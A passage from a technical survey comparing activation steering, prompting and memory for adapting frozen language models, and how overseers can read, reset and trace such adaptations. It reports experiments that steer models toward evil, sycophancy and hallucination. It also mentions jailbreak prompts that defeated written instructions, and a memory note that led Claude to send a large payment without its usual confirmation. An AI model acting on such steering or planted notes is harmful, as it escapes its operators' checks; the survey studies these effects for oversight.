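$$h_i'=h_i+\alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z,\qquad \lambda(h_i)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $w$ and $b$ define a small trained detector, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength that the operator sets. With $w=(1,0)$, $b=-1$, $z=(0,2)$ and $\alpha=1$, a hidden state of $(3,1)$ gives $\lambda=2$ and moves to $(3,5)$. A hidden state of $(0.5,1)$ gives $\lambda=0$ and does not change.

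To train the controller for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte prompt the model to show the trait and keep only the answers that judges rate as both coherent and successful, so the training data includes only cases where the prompt worked. They then adjust $w$, $b$ and $z$ until the steered hidden states match the prompted ones. One version of the controller acts at a single layer and another at every layer.

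The comparison covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Any method can show more of a trait if its answers are allowed to become less coherent, so the strength of each controller was adjusted until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows how strongly the answers then expressed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the controllers except the mean difference were trained to copy the hidden states that the prompts produced.

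| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token helped every model when steering was applied at a single layer, but made little difference when it was applied at every layer. One likely reason is that later layers partly correct badly placed steering. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered hidden states with prompted ones. At the layer where steering was applied, single-layer steering matched the prompted states less closely than no steering did, but a few layers later it matched them more closely.

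On AxBench, the every-layer controller scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B against 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B. The other versions they tested on the 9B model show where the improvement came from:

| Training aim | Constant, one layer | Per token, one layer | Constant, every layer | Per token, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the example answers likely | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
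| Copy prompted hidden states | 0.903 | 0.900 | 1.053 | 1.120 |

Copying the prompt's hidden states raised the score by about 0.23 to 0.30, and acting at every layer added another 0.12 to 0.22. Using a separate strength for each token, the paper's most distinctive idea, added at most 0.07. The results were less regular on the 2B model, where copying hidden states at a single layer lowered the score.

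The win over prompting is also narrow. It came from including the concept more strongly, and on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. For AxBench, the controllers were trained on answers from a stronger model, so they were no longer just reproducing what Gemma does when prompted. The prompting score comes from the original benchmark, where nobody had searched for a better wording, and a prompt search like GEPA might well recover the 0.045 points.

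### Using both at once

The results on IFEval, the instruction-following test, were mixed. Heyman and Vandeputte used instructions about the format of an answer, such as writing it in capital letters or as JSON, and a program checked the answers. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, then the coherence score. The controller is the single-layer version, trained to make correct answers likely.

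| | Neither | Controller | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 / 92.4 | 62.8 / 89.1 | 72.5 / 84.6 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 / 94.3 | 54.9 / 89.5 | 66.8 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 / 90.5 | 62.7 / 87.6 | 61.8 / 81.5 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 / 96.6 | 66.1 / 95.5 | 85.7 / 94.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

The controller alone beat the prompt only on Mistral. Applying the controller at every layer raised Gemma-2-2B to 68.7%, just above its prompt, but left Gemma-2-9B almost 14 points below its prompt. Some of these failures are unavoidable because a single vector for "write in sections" can't specify the number in an instruction such as "write three sections". On the remaining instructions, the every-layer controller beat prompting on three of the four models. Copying hidden states worked less well here than on the other tests, which suggests that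 the effect of a formatting instruction doesn't lie along one direction.

Combining the prompt with a controller raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone. The drop in coherence ranged from almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B to 6 points on Mistral, and reached about 10 points in some combinations with a controller at every layer. The higher accuracy may be worth the lost coherence when software has to parse the output.

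Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation for why the effects add up. They treat the model as if it held a belief about which of two concepts applies, for example whether it is playing a psychopath or its usual self. In Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence, so on a logarithmic scale the two add. Bigelow and colleagues argue that worked examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the prior. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the probability $p$ of the behaviour follows

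$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

where $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $a$ and $\gamma$ measure the effect of each method, and $\kappa$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

With $b=-4$, $a=\gamma=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the probability of the behaviour reaches 50% after 16 examples without steering, because $\sqrt{16}=4$. Steering with $m=1$ reduces this to 9 examples, and $m=2$ reduces it to 4. The change can be abrupt. With 9 examples in the context, raising $m$ from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A steering strength that seems harmless in a short conversation could therefore make the behaviour likely in a longer one, so a safety test has to vary steering strength and conversation length together.

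They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples and yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They fitted the formula on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. They also tested the account on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

This is strong evidence that the two effects add on the logarithmic scale, at least for choices between two options. It is weaker evidence that the model does anything like Bayesian reasoning, because any two influences that add to the score of "Yes" would produce the same curves. The formula describes averages over many questions, and it fails when steering is too strong. On another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

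The IFEval results allow a rough check on a different kind of task. On Phi-3-mini, the prompt alone raised the log odds of following an instruction by about 3.0, and the controller alone raised them by about 2.5. If these effects added, the combination would reach 97%, but it reached 89.8%. Some shortfall is expected because the average mixes easy instructions with ones the controller can't express. The two accounts are also more compatible than they might seem, because Bigelow and colleagues measured a single token, "Yes" or "No", where a constant push is enough, while Heyman and Vandeputte studied long answers, where it matters which tokens get the push.

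### Where steering beats a prompt

A mean difference captures everything that differs between two sets of examples. If the angry texts in a training set are mostly about football, the "anger" vector will partly be a football vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out such accidents by comparing the target concept with many others. They subtract the average over all concepts, $\mu_G$, from the target's mean $\mu_t$ and keep only part of the result:

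$$v=P(\mu_t-\mu_G),\qquad A=S_t-\frac{r}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N}S_c$$

The matrix $S_c$ describes how far the hidden states for concept $c$ spread from $\mu_G$ in each direction, $\mathcal N$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets their weight. $P$ projects onto the leading eigenvectors of $A$, the directions in which the target concept's states spread most compared with those of the other concepts.

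For example, suppose there are only two concepts, the target with mean $(2,2)$ and another with mean $(-2,-2)$. The target's two numbers vary independently with variances 3 and 1, and the other concept's with variances 1 and 4. The means contribute equally to both matrices and cancel when $r=1$, which leaves $A$ with 2 and −3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is $(1,0)$, so the method turns $(2,2)$ into $(2,0)$ and drops the second number, which varies mostly for reasons unrelated to the target.

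To test whether this works in a real model, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and deliberately drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic. Without the projection, the vector pointed largely along the topic (cosine 0.85) and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543.

They then compared methods on four tests. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. The TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. For personality and emotion, each method had to keep fluency and relevance above 85%.

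| | AxBench (0–2) | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive subspace | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Prompting won on AxBench and lost on the other three tests, and the same happened with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some margins were tiny, such as 86.3 against 85.8 for personality on Qwen.

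I would not read too much into these wins, one might say, until someone tries a better prompt.

The prompt was a short instruction to incorporate the concept, and on TruthfulQA Gemma scored lower with it than with no prompt. Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering methods separately for each concept but describe no search for better prompt wording. Even the plain mean difference beat this prompt on three tests. In Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test, by contrast, the mean difference scored about 30 and prompts scored 72 to 96. The two studies used different traits and scoring, but prompt quality probably explains part of the disagreement.

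Xenos and colleagues also asked 23 people to rate 296 of the AxBench answers, and the raters ranked the methods in the same order as the judge model did. None of those answers came from prompting, so the ratings support the ranking of steering methods, but the comparison with prompts relies only on the judge model.

Steering may have an advantage over prompting in long conversations, because the system applies it at every token, while an instruction at the start gets further away. In a test of Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, which covered only five concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with contrastive-subspace steering and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With mean-difference steering, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

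### Broad traits and exact words

The clearest evidence on which behaviours suit which method comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. They tested the same aims at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model might have to express autonomy. At the second, it has to do so by describing decisions as its own, and at the third it has to use the word "self-authored". There were eight targets at each level in each of three areas: personality, sentiment and features of language. A judge scored the target, the response to the request and the fluency from 0 to 4. These are the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas:

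| | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as an instruction for a broad aim but not for exact wording, where the mean-difference vector was almost useless and even the trained vector did far worse than the instruction. Increasing the strength didn't help, because the answers deteriorated before the required word appeared. Steering failed in the same way on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On those two models, prompting also did better than steering for broad aims when the prompt included three worked examples.

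This pattern fits most of the other results. Prompting did well on AxBench, which contains many specific concepts. Steering was most competitive on personality, emotion and truthfulness, which are tendencies that run through a whole answer. Stored memories behaved similarly, since a shift in activations could carry a general preference but rarely a specific detail such as a dog's name. So a prompt is the better choice for a required word, number or format. Steering is worth trying for tone or character, though the case for choosing it over a good prompt is weak even there. The case is stronger when users may try to override the instruction, because Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS vectors meant to suppress a concept held up against jailbreak prompts that defeated written instructions.

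All of this evidence comes from small models, most of them from 2024 and with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma-3-27B, is from 2025. On AxBench, moving from 2 to 9 billion parameters raised the prompting score by 0.34 and the ReFT-r1 score by 0.12, so prompting may have a larger lead on current models, which follow instructions much better. Controllers that copy a prompt's effect might keep up, because they would have a better effect to copy. Testing either possibility requires access to the hidden states of a much larger model.

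## Measuring what the adaptation did

A benchmark score shows whether an adapted model does better than it did before. It does not show which part of the adaptation made the difference, or whether an operator could undo it. For that, an overseer has to read, set, reset and trace the adaptive state, and some methods make this much easier than others:

| Method | Read | Set | Reset | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
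| Prompt | The full text | Write a sentence | Restore the old text | Rerun without the sentence |
| Retrieved documents | The text, its source and its search score | Edit the document | Delete the document, its index entry and cached copies | Rerun with one passage replaced |
| Model-written notes | The text, but not how broadly the model will apply it | Edit the note | Restore a saved copy of the whole memory | Rerun with the note blank or replaced |
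| Soft prompt, prefix | Numbers only | Train new vectors | Remove the vectors and clear the cache | Rerun without them |
| Steering vector | Numbers, plus the examples behind them | Compute from examples and choose a strength | Set the strength to zero and clear the cache | Rerun at other strengths |
| Controller | The strength it chose for each request or token | Override the strength | Switch it off and clear the cache | Override the strength and rerun |
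| Stateful controller | Numbers only | Load a saved state | Zero the state, or restore a saved one, and clear the cache | Rerun with the state zeroed or swapped |
| Decoding-time control | The rule, or each source's probabilities | Change the rule or its weight | Set the weight to zero | Arithmetic for one token, a rerun for the whole answer |

Text is the only kind of state that people can read directly, but experiments by Liang and colleagues showed that a note's wording is a poor guide to what the model will do with it. Similarly, an operator who writes a sentence into a prompt controls the text but not the model's behaviour. A matrix is harder to set, because an operator can load the state left by an earlier conversation, but δ-mem and Recursive SALM offer no reliable way to write in a particular fact.

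Every method in the table allows a full reset, because a frozen model's output depends only on its weights, its input and its adaptive state. Restoring the original state $s_0$ therefore restores the original probability $p_\theta(y\mid x,s_0)$ of every answer. Removing one item while keeping the rest is harder, because traces of it may survive elsewhere. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks the parts of an agent in a similar order, with its self-description easiest to inspect and revert, its memory harder and its weights hardest. The paper's numbers for these properties are illustrative rather than measured.

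Tracing takes the most work, since it nearly always means running the model again with something changed.

### What a controller's log records

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its hidden states under any adaptation method, including prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte compared hidden states with and without the steering instruction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, recorded them in a frozen model that was processing an agent's ordinary text history. The argument that controllers expose variables inside the model, while a prompt leaves it a black box, is therefore wrong for anyone with the weights. It also fails for closed models, because customers who can't reach the hidden states can't attach a controller either.

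A controller adds a small variable that acts on the computation by design. In Weighted Activation Steering, the strength $s$ multiplies every change the controller makes to the hidden states. An operator knows where to find $s$ and can override it, and setting it to zero removes the controller's influence. To get a comparable variable for a prompted model, a researcher would have to find a suitable direction in a space of thousands of dimensions and show that the model uses it.

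The logged values of $s$ record what the controller did, not the model's disposition. Suppose a controller adds 2 to the log odds of refusing. If the model would have refused half the time, the chance of refusal rises to 88%. If it would have refused 98% of the time, the chance rises to 99.7%. The logged values are the same in both cases, but the controller changes the outcome far more often in the first. A variable can also affect the computation without meaning anything, and this may be true of the same controller's layer weights.

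### Zero, shuffle or swap the state

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* that a log alone can't establish what caused an answer. Suppose two systems produce identical observations but respond differently to a share $\rho$ of the interventions a tester might try. A method that uses only the observations must make the same predictions for both, so its error rate on at least one is at least $\rho/2$.

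Suppose an agent that files expense claims retrieves a note about checking receipts and then checks the receipt. The note may have caused the check, or the agent may always check receipts. The log is identical in both cases, so in the worst case, someone who has only the log can do no better than guess at random which is true. Running the agent again with the note blanked shows whether it would have checked anyway.

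A tester can set the state to zero, shuffle its contents, or swap in the state from another task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran such tests on the text memories of four agent systems with frozen models, one of them Dynamic Cheatsheet. Some memories were full records of successful past attempts, and others were short lessons drawn from them. The researchers emptied each kind of memory while keeping its heading, or replaced it with irrelevant material. They also shuffled the steps in the records, and garbled the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

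Emptying or replacing the full records sharply lowered the agents' success on most tasks, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. This held in an offline system tested with six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, even though the larger models should have written better lessons.

ReasoningBank is a system that stores only lessons. Removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with garbled lessons, irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols worked about as well as keeping them, and occasionally slightly better. For reasons that remain unclear, most of the benefit seems to have come from having a block of text where the lessons would go, rather than from the advice itself.

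This does not mean that agents ignore notes in general. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured success rates, so a lesson could have changed an agent's actions without changing its score. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, one note about skipping confirmation made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a large payment that it always queried without the note. That note recorded a user's permission, which the model could not have known about otherwise. General advice about using websites may only repeat what the model already does.

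An agent also can't easily make up for missing notes on its own progress by guessing. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the agent saves files as it works because its context is too short for the whole task. The researchers copied each run just after the software first cleared the context. One copy kept its files, another got blank files, and a third got files of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank files and by 11.5 with the wrong ones. In an online shopping environment, it fell by 29.4 points with blank files. The copies were identical before the split, so the comparison isolates the effect of the files. However, the researchers had trained this model's weights to use such files, and a frozen model might depend on them less.

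### Why the choice of replacement matters

The same tests work on vectors and matrices. Haq zeroed and swapped the 64-number state of Recursive SALM, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Results can be harder to interpret when the state is zeroed, because the rest of the system may not be able to handle a value of zero.

*MetaState* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Zeroing the previous state at every step barely affected one model, Dream. With another, LLaDA, the score on school mathematics problems fell 15.9 points below that of the model with no memory module at all. Suppose the full system had been 5 points better than the plain model. Zeroing the state would then have cost 20.9 points, but the memory's benefit would still have been only 5. A tester therefore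 needs to measure two differences:

$$\text{benefit}=A(\text{real state})-A(\text{no module}),\qquad \text{dependence}=A(\text{real state})-A(\text{swapped state})$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A system can depend strongly on its state without benefiting from it.

Swapping in a state from another case removes the right information and also adds misleading information. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested an internal channel that broadcasts information within a language model. On questions classed as local, replacing the broadcast with zeros or an average changed the number of correct answers by −14 to +17, while replacing it with a broadcast from another case lowered the number by 8 to 76. On questions that required combining information, all three replacements left the models 98 to 163 answers below what an ideal predictor could achieve from the remaining memory alone, so the replacements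 had also disrupted the models' use of the information that remained. If zeroing, averaging and swapping all lower accuracy, the state probably matters, but if only swapping does, the misleading information may be the cause.

Chance differences between runs can also look like effects. If an agent succeeds about half the time, 200 independent runs with a note and 200 without it give a standard error of 5 points for the difference, which is only enough to detect an effect of about 10 points. Testing 40 notes by removing one at a time would take 200 runs for each note, plus 200 with all the notes present, and would still miss the effect of any two notes that duplicate each other.

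### Replay with retrieval held fixed

Editing an entry in a searchable memory changes the words that the model reads and can change which entries the search returns. Lu, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use*. Their system first answers an arithmetic problem without memory. If the model's confidence is low, the system retrieves general rules or worked examples and tries again. It keeps the new answer only if that answer passes format checks and confidence has risen by a set margin.

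This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by 7.0 points on the SVAMP benchmark and 7.7 points on ASDiv. A second attempt without memory raised neither score, so extra computation alone does not explain the gains.

The researchers then edited some entries, either repairing or corrupting them, and ran the problems again. In one version the search ran freely, and in the other each problem kept the entries it had retrieved before the edit. These are the changes in accuracy, in points:

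| | Free search: repaired | Free search: corrupted | Fixed search: repaired | Fixed search: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | −3.0 | −4.2 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| MultiArith | −2.2 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +0.6 |

When the search was free to retrieve different entries after the repair, repairing entries appeared to hurt performance on both benchmarks, and on MultiArith it appeared to do more harm than corrupting them. Much of this was due to the search, which returned the same entries as before for only about 1% of the ASDiv problems and 25% of the MultiArith problems. When the retrieved entries were held constant, repaired entries gave better results on both benchmarks.

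The evidence that the wording itself mattered is thin. On ASDiv, the system retrieved an edited entry for 105 problems. The repaired version was right and the corrupted one wrong on 14 of them, and the reverse happened on 8, a net difference of 5.7 points. A simple sign test on that split gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.14. Lu and colleagues report a much smaller value, 0.0022, but they tested whether the difference is concentrated in these 105 problems, which it has to be because the other problems received exactly the same text in both versions. The totals also don't quite match. The repaired version was ahead by eight answers overall but by only six on these problems, although the results on the rest should have been identical.

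Holding the search results fixed isolates the effect of an entry's wording. An operator about to edit a live memory also needs the result when the search is free to return different entries, because that is what users will experience.

### Test a probe where conditions have changed

A probe can succeed because of some accident in its training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested for this with a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a record of controlled actions and their effects, followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, the record might show that pressing a button lights a lamp two steps later, and the question might be "Does the button act directly on the lamp?" or "Is the delay two steps?"

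Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 504 questions from 12 families of such systems and tested them on 360 questions from six others. They replaced the names of actions and states with neutral tokens, reassigned at random each time, so that a probe could not memorise them. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions, so guessing scores 0.5:

| | Original conditions | Renamed | Changed delays |
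|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question alone | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| The model's own yes-or-no scores | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Rules stored outside the model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The linear probe scores very well under the original conditions, loses some accuracy with new names, and falls close to chance when the delays change. The nonlinear probe scores below chance with the new delays, which suggests that it learned a pattern that they reversed. Every score in the last column is a multiple of one twelfth, so there may have been few questions of this kind, and the exact values may be imprecise. Even so, no one could have predicted the drop from the original result alone.

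The control in the first row, a classifier that saw only the words of the question, scored 0.736, so part of the probe's success may have come from how the questions were worded. The stored rules did best, but their designers had built the system for exactly this kind of question. The system accepts a rule only when controlled trials support it.

The second row shows another common mistake, which is to assume that a model uses a property because a probe can decode it. From the same hidden states, the probe could tell the right answer 96% of the time, while the model's own preference for "Yes" or "No" was right only 65% of the time. AxBench's linear probe was similarly good at detection but poor at steering. To test whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes.

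### Predicting whether steering will work

A probe can still be useful for prediction even if it does not identify a cause. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result of steering from the first few tokens of an answer. They generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as missing the concept, successfully steered, or incoherent. Steering succeeded in 11% to 23% of answers, depending on the model and the steering method.

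One study ran the first few tokens of each steered answer through the model again without steering. Since the text was identical, any difference between the two sets of hidden states came from the steering vector. The most informative measures were the steering vector's cosine with this difference and its cosine with the steered state. A classifier based on decision trees used these and other measurements at several tokens and layers to predict the outcome.

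The classifier's macro-F1 score is the average of its F1 scores for the three outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of its actual cases that the classifier finds. For mean-difference vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.8 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.72 on 30 concepts absent from training. For vectors from a linear probe, it was 0.65 to 0.69 on those 30 concepts.

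The classifier was best at spotting answers that would become incoherent, and found 87% to 93% of them. Its most common mistake was predicting that the concept would be missing, which it did in 20% to 37% of the cases where steering succeeded. Not all of its accuracy comes from hidden states, because it also received the steering strength as an input, which is itself a good predictor of the outcome.

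The predictions are accurate enough to save computation but too unreliable to replace checking the finished answer. Fan and colleagues used them to rank the possible strengths for each prompt and tried at most 20. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating 11% as many tokens.

### Predicting when an agent needs its memory

Wang, Yao and colleagues asked a similar question about long agent tasks. They collected 72,912 points at which an agent was about to act. A language model marked the points where the agent should compress its history, or where it needed information that was no longer in its context. The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token before each action.

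| | Compression needed | Earlier information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Those and other visible facts, such as the tool in use | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Final hidden state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The scores use the same measure as AxBench's detection test, so guessing would score 0.5. The length of the history alone is a fairly good guide to when it needs compressing, and the hidden state adds only a little. The hidden state adds much more for recalling earlier information, because visible facts are hardly better than guessing there. The recall probe scored slightly higher at a middle layer (0.780) than at the last layer.

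Keeping only the task description and the two most recent exchanges used 26% of the tokens, and the scores were still 0.776 and 0.761. So most of what the probes needed was in the recent context.

Wang and colleagues describe their results as predictive, not causal. The probes predict where another model would mark a need, and that model could be wrong. A more direct test would be to give the agent the missing information at a random half of the predicted points and compare how often it completes the task with and without it.

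### Revert the change and measure what remains

A reversal test undoes one part of an adaptation and compares the resulting behaviour with the original. Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description calling for careful answers, then replaced it with one calling for quick, decisive answers. Under the second description, the agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories.

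On five difficult workplace decisions, a judge model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 originally, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the old description returned. The share of the change that remained was

$$H=\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

An operator who checked only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal. The result comes from five tasks, one model and one judge, but the mechanism is plausible because the stored memories favoured quick answers.

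A second experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three repetitions. It replaced the judge with two measures of how far each answer had moved from the original. Between 78% and 95% of the change remained after the reversal. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment provided, because the memory was now a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to either description. The "reverted" agent had these items as well as the original description, and they alone could change its answers. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the reversal, perhaps because the model imitated the short answers in its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate a lasting effect of the edited description from the effect of any extra text.

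The original answers had a distance of zero because the experiment compared them with themselves. Comparing two separate runs with the same prompt would have shown how much answers vary without any change.

If the operator in a reversal test restores the description and clears the memory, a frozen model receives exactly the same input as before. Its answers can then differ only by chance, so a finding of no lasting change follows from the design. With a frozen model, the test therefore checks for leftover state. The most useful comparison is between the retained memory and neutral text of the same length, which would show how much of the remaining change comes from the memory's content.

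### Measure improvement with experience

Agents that keep notes or tools are supposed to improve as they work, and a single score at the end can't show whether they did. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measured the whole learning curve. Their agents played chess, Go and Hex on small boards, and the video game NetHack. The weights stayed fixed and every game started with a fresh context, so an agent could carry over only the files it had written, including notes, strategies and Python programs. One Claude Fable 5 agent wrote its own chess engine and improved it after particular losses.

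In the main chess experiment, each of 20 rounds had 16 training games, which the agent could study before revising its files. It also played 12 test games of the same difficulty and 12 against stronger opponents, and it never saw the results of either. The researchers define plasticity as the gain in test score divided by the cost of learning:

$$P=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}$$

Here $S_0$ and $S_T$ are the scores at the start and after round $T$, and $C_T$ is the total cost of the training games and revisions up to then. An agent that gains 30 points for $100 has a plasticity of 300 points per $1,000. This figure falls if the agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving, so the researchers also fit a smooth curve and calculate plasticity at the point where the agent has made about 90% of its gain. The last column below uses that version, averaged over the three board games:

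| | Chess score at start | Chess score, last five rounds | Plasticity per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

Fable 5 was the best player at the end, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most for its cost. This ranking does not hold for every task. In NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420. Plasticity also depends on model prices, so a price cut would raise it without any change in how the agent learns.

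The learning curve shows that an agent improved, but not that its files caused the improvement. Singh and colleagues had a model check whether the agent used a relevant file for each move. Agents that rarely used their files tended to improve little, and GPT-5.6 Luna ignored them in about 98% of relevant chess moves. But frequent use did not guarantee improvement. In Go, Claude Opus 4.8 went from using its files successfully in about 60% of relevant moves to 93%, while its test score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

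The researchers describe these figures as observational and suggest removing or replacing files to test their effects. They did not compare the agents with others that revised their files just as much but had no games to learn from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra time spent writing programs.

### When the adaptation was trained on the measure

A measure loses much of its value as evidence once someone has used it to build the adaptation. The clearest case is a probe whose direction is also used for steering. Suppose the probe's score for honesty is $w\cdot h$ with $w=(0.6,0.8)$, and the system steers by adding $2w$ to every hidden state. Because $w$ has length 1, the score always rises by exactly 2. For $h=(1,0)$, the new state is $(2.2,1.6)$ and the score rises from 0.6 to 2.6. If the model's answer depends only on $0.8h_1-0.6h_2$, it stays the same despite the higher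 honesty score, because that quantity is 0.8 both before and after steering.

The same problem can arise less directly. The loss for Weighted Activation Steering pushes $s$ towards 1 on a set of harmful prompts, so high values of $s$ on similar prompts show only that training worked. Fan and colleagues trained their classifier on a judge model's labels and scored it against labels from the same judge. They checked 600 of the judge's labels against human ratings and found good agreement. Most other studies in this area do not report such a check.

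Picking the version with the best test score also inflates the result, as it does in a prompt search. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of winning each game and never improves. With 12 test games in each of 20 rounds, its best score would be about 77% on average, through luck. Averaging the last five rounds, as Singh and colleagues did for the chess scores above, avoids this because nobody picked those rounds for their results.

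## Choosing and combining methods: a worked case

Suppose a heating company wants an assistant to answer its customers' messages. The assistant has to sound calm and plain, and it has to know each customer's boiler model and last service date. When an engineer corrects its advice, it should get the next similar case right. If its advice starts to change, an auditor has to be able to find out why.

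Five questions help the company choose a method for each need. What access does the company have to the model? Does the need concern an exact fact or a general tendency? How often will the content change? How much does the method add to the cost of a request? What must the company measure to know that the method works? The question about access comes first because its answer rules out some methods for all four needs.

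### What commercial interfaces expose

The company could pay for a closed model or run an open one, such as Qwen3-4B, on its own hardware. A closed model returns little beyond text. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists search results and token probabilities among the extra data a caller can request, but not hidden states. Steering vectors and controllers therefore need the open model. The closed model GPT-6 Astra also can't be fine-tuned, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

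Even token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they can return probabilities only when they answer without reasoning first. Developers can call Claude through OpenAI's software, but this route ignores the settings for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

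Google once published a guide to these probabilities, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. More recently, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that the omission is intentional for all 3.X models, with no mention of Gemini 4. The heating company should therefore avoid any design that depends on token probabilities, such as one that passes a message to a person whenever the model's answer has a low probability.

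Stored memories are much easier to access. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes file commands, such as create, replace and delete, that Claude can request. The developer's application runs them on its own storage, so it can log or refuse each one. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted alternative, still in beta, in which Anthropic keeps the files and the developer can read, edit and delete them. OpenAI's file search can return the text it found, with the file's identifier and a relevance score.

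### Keeping the tone

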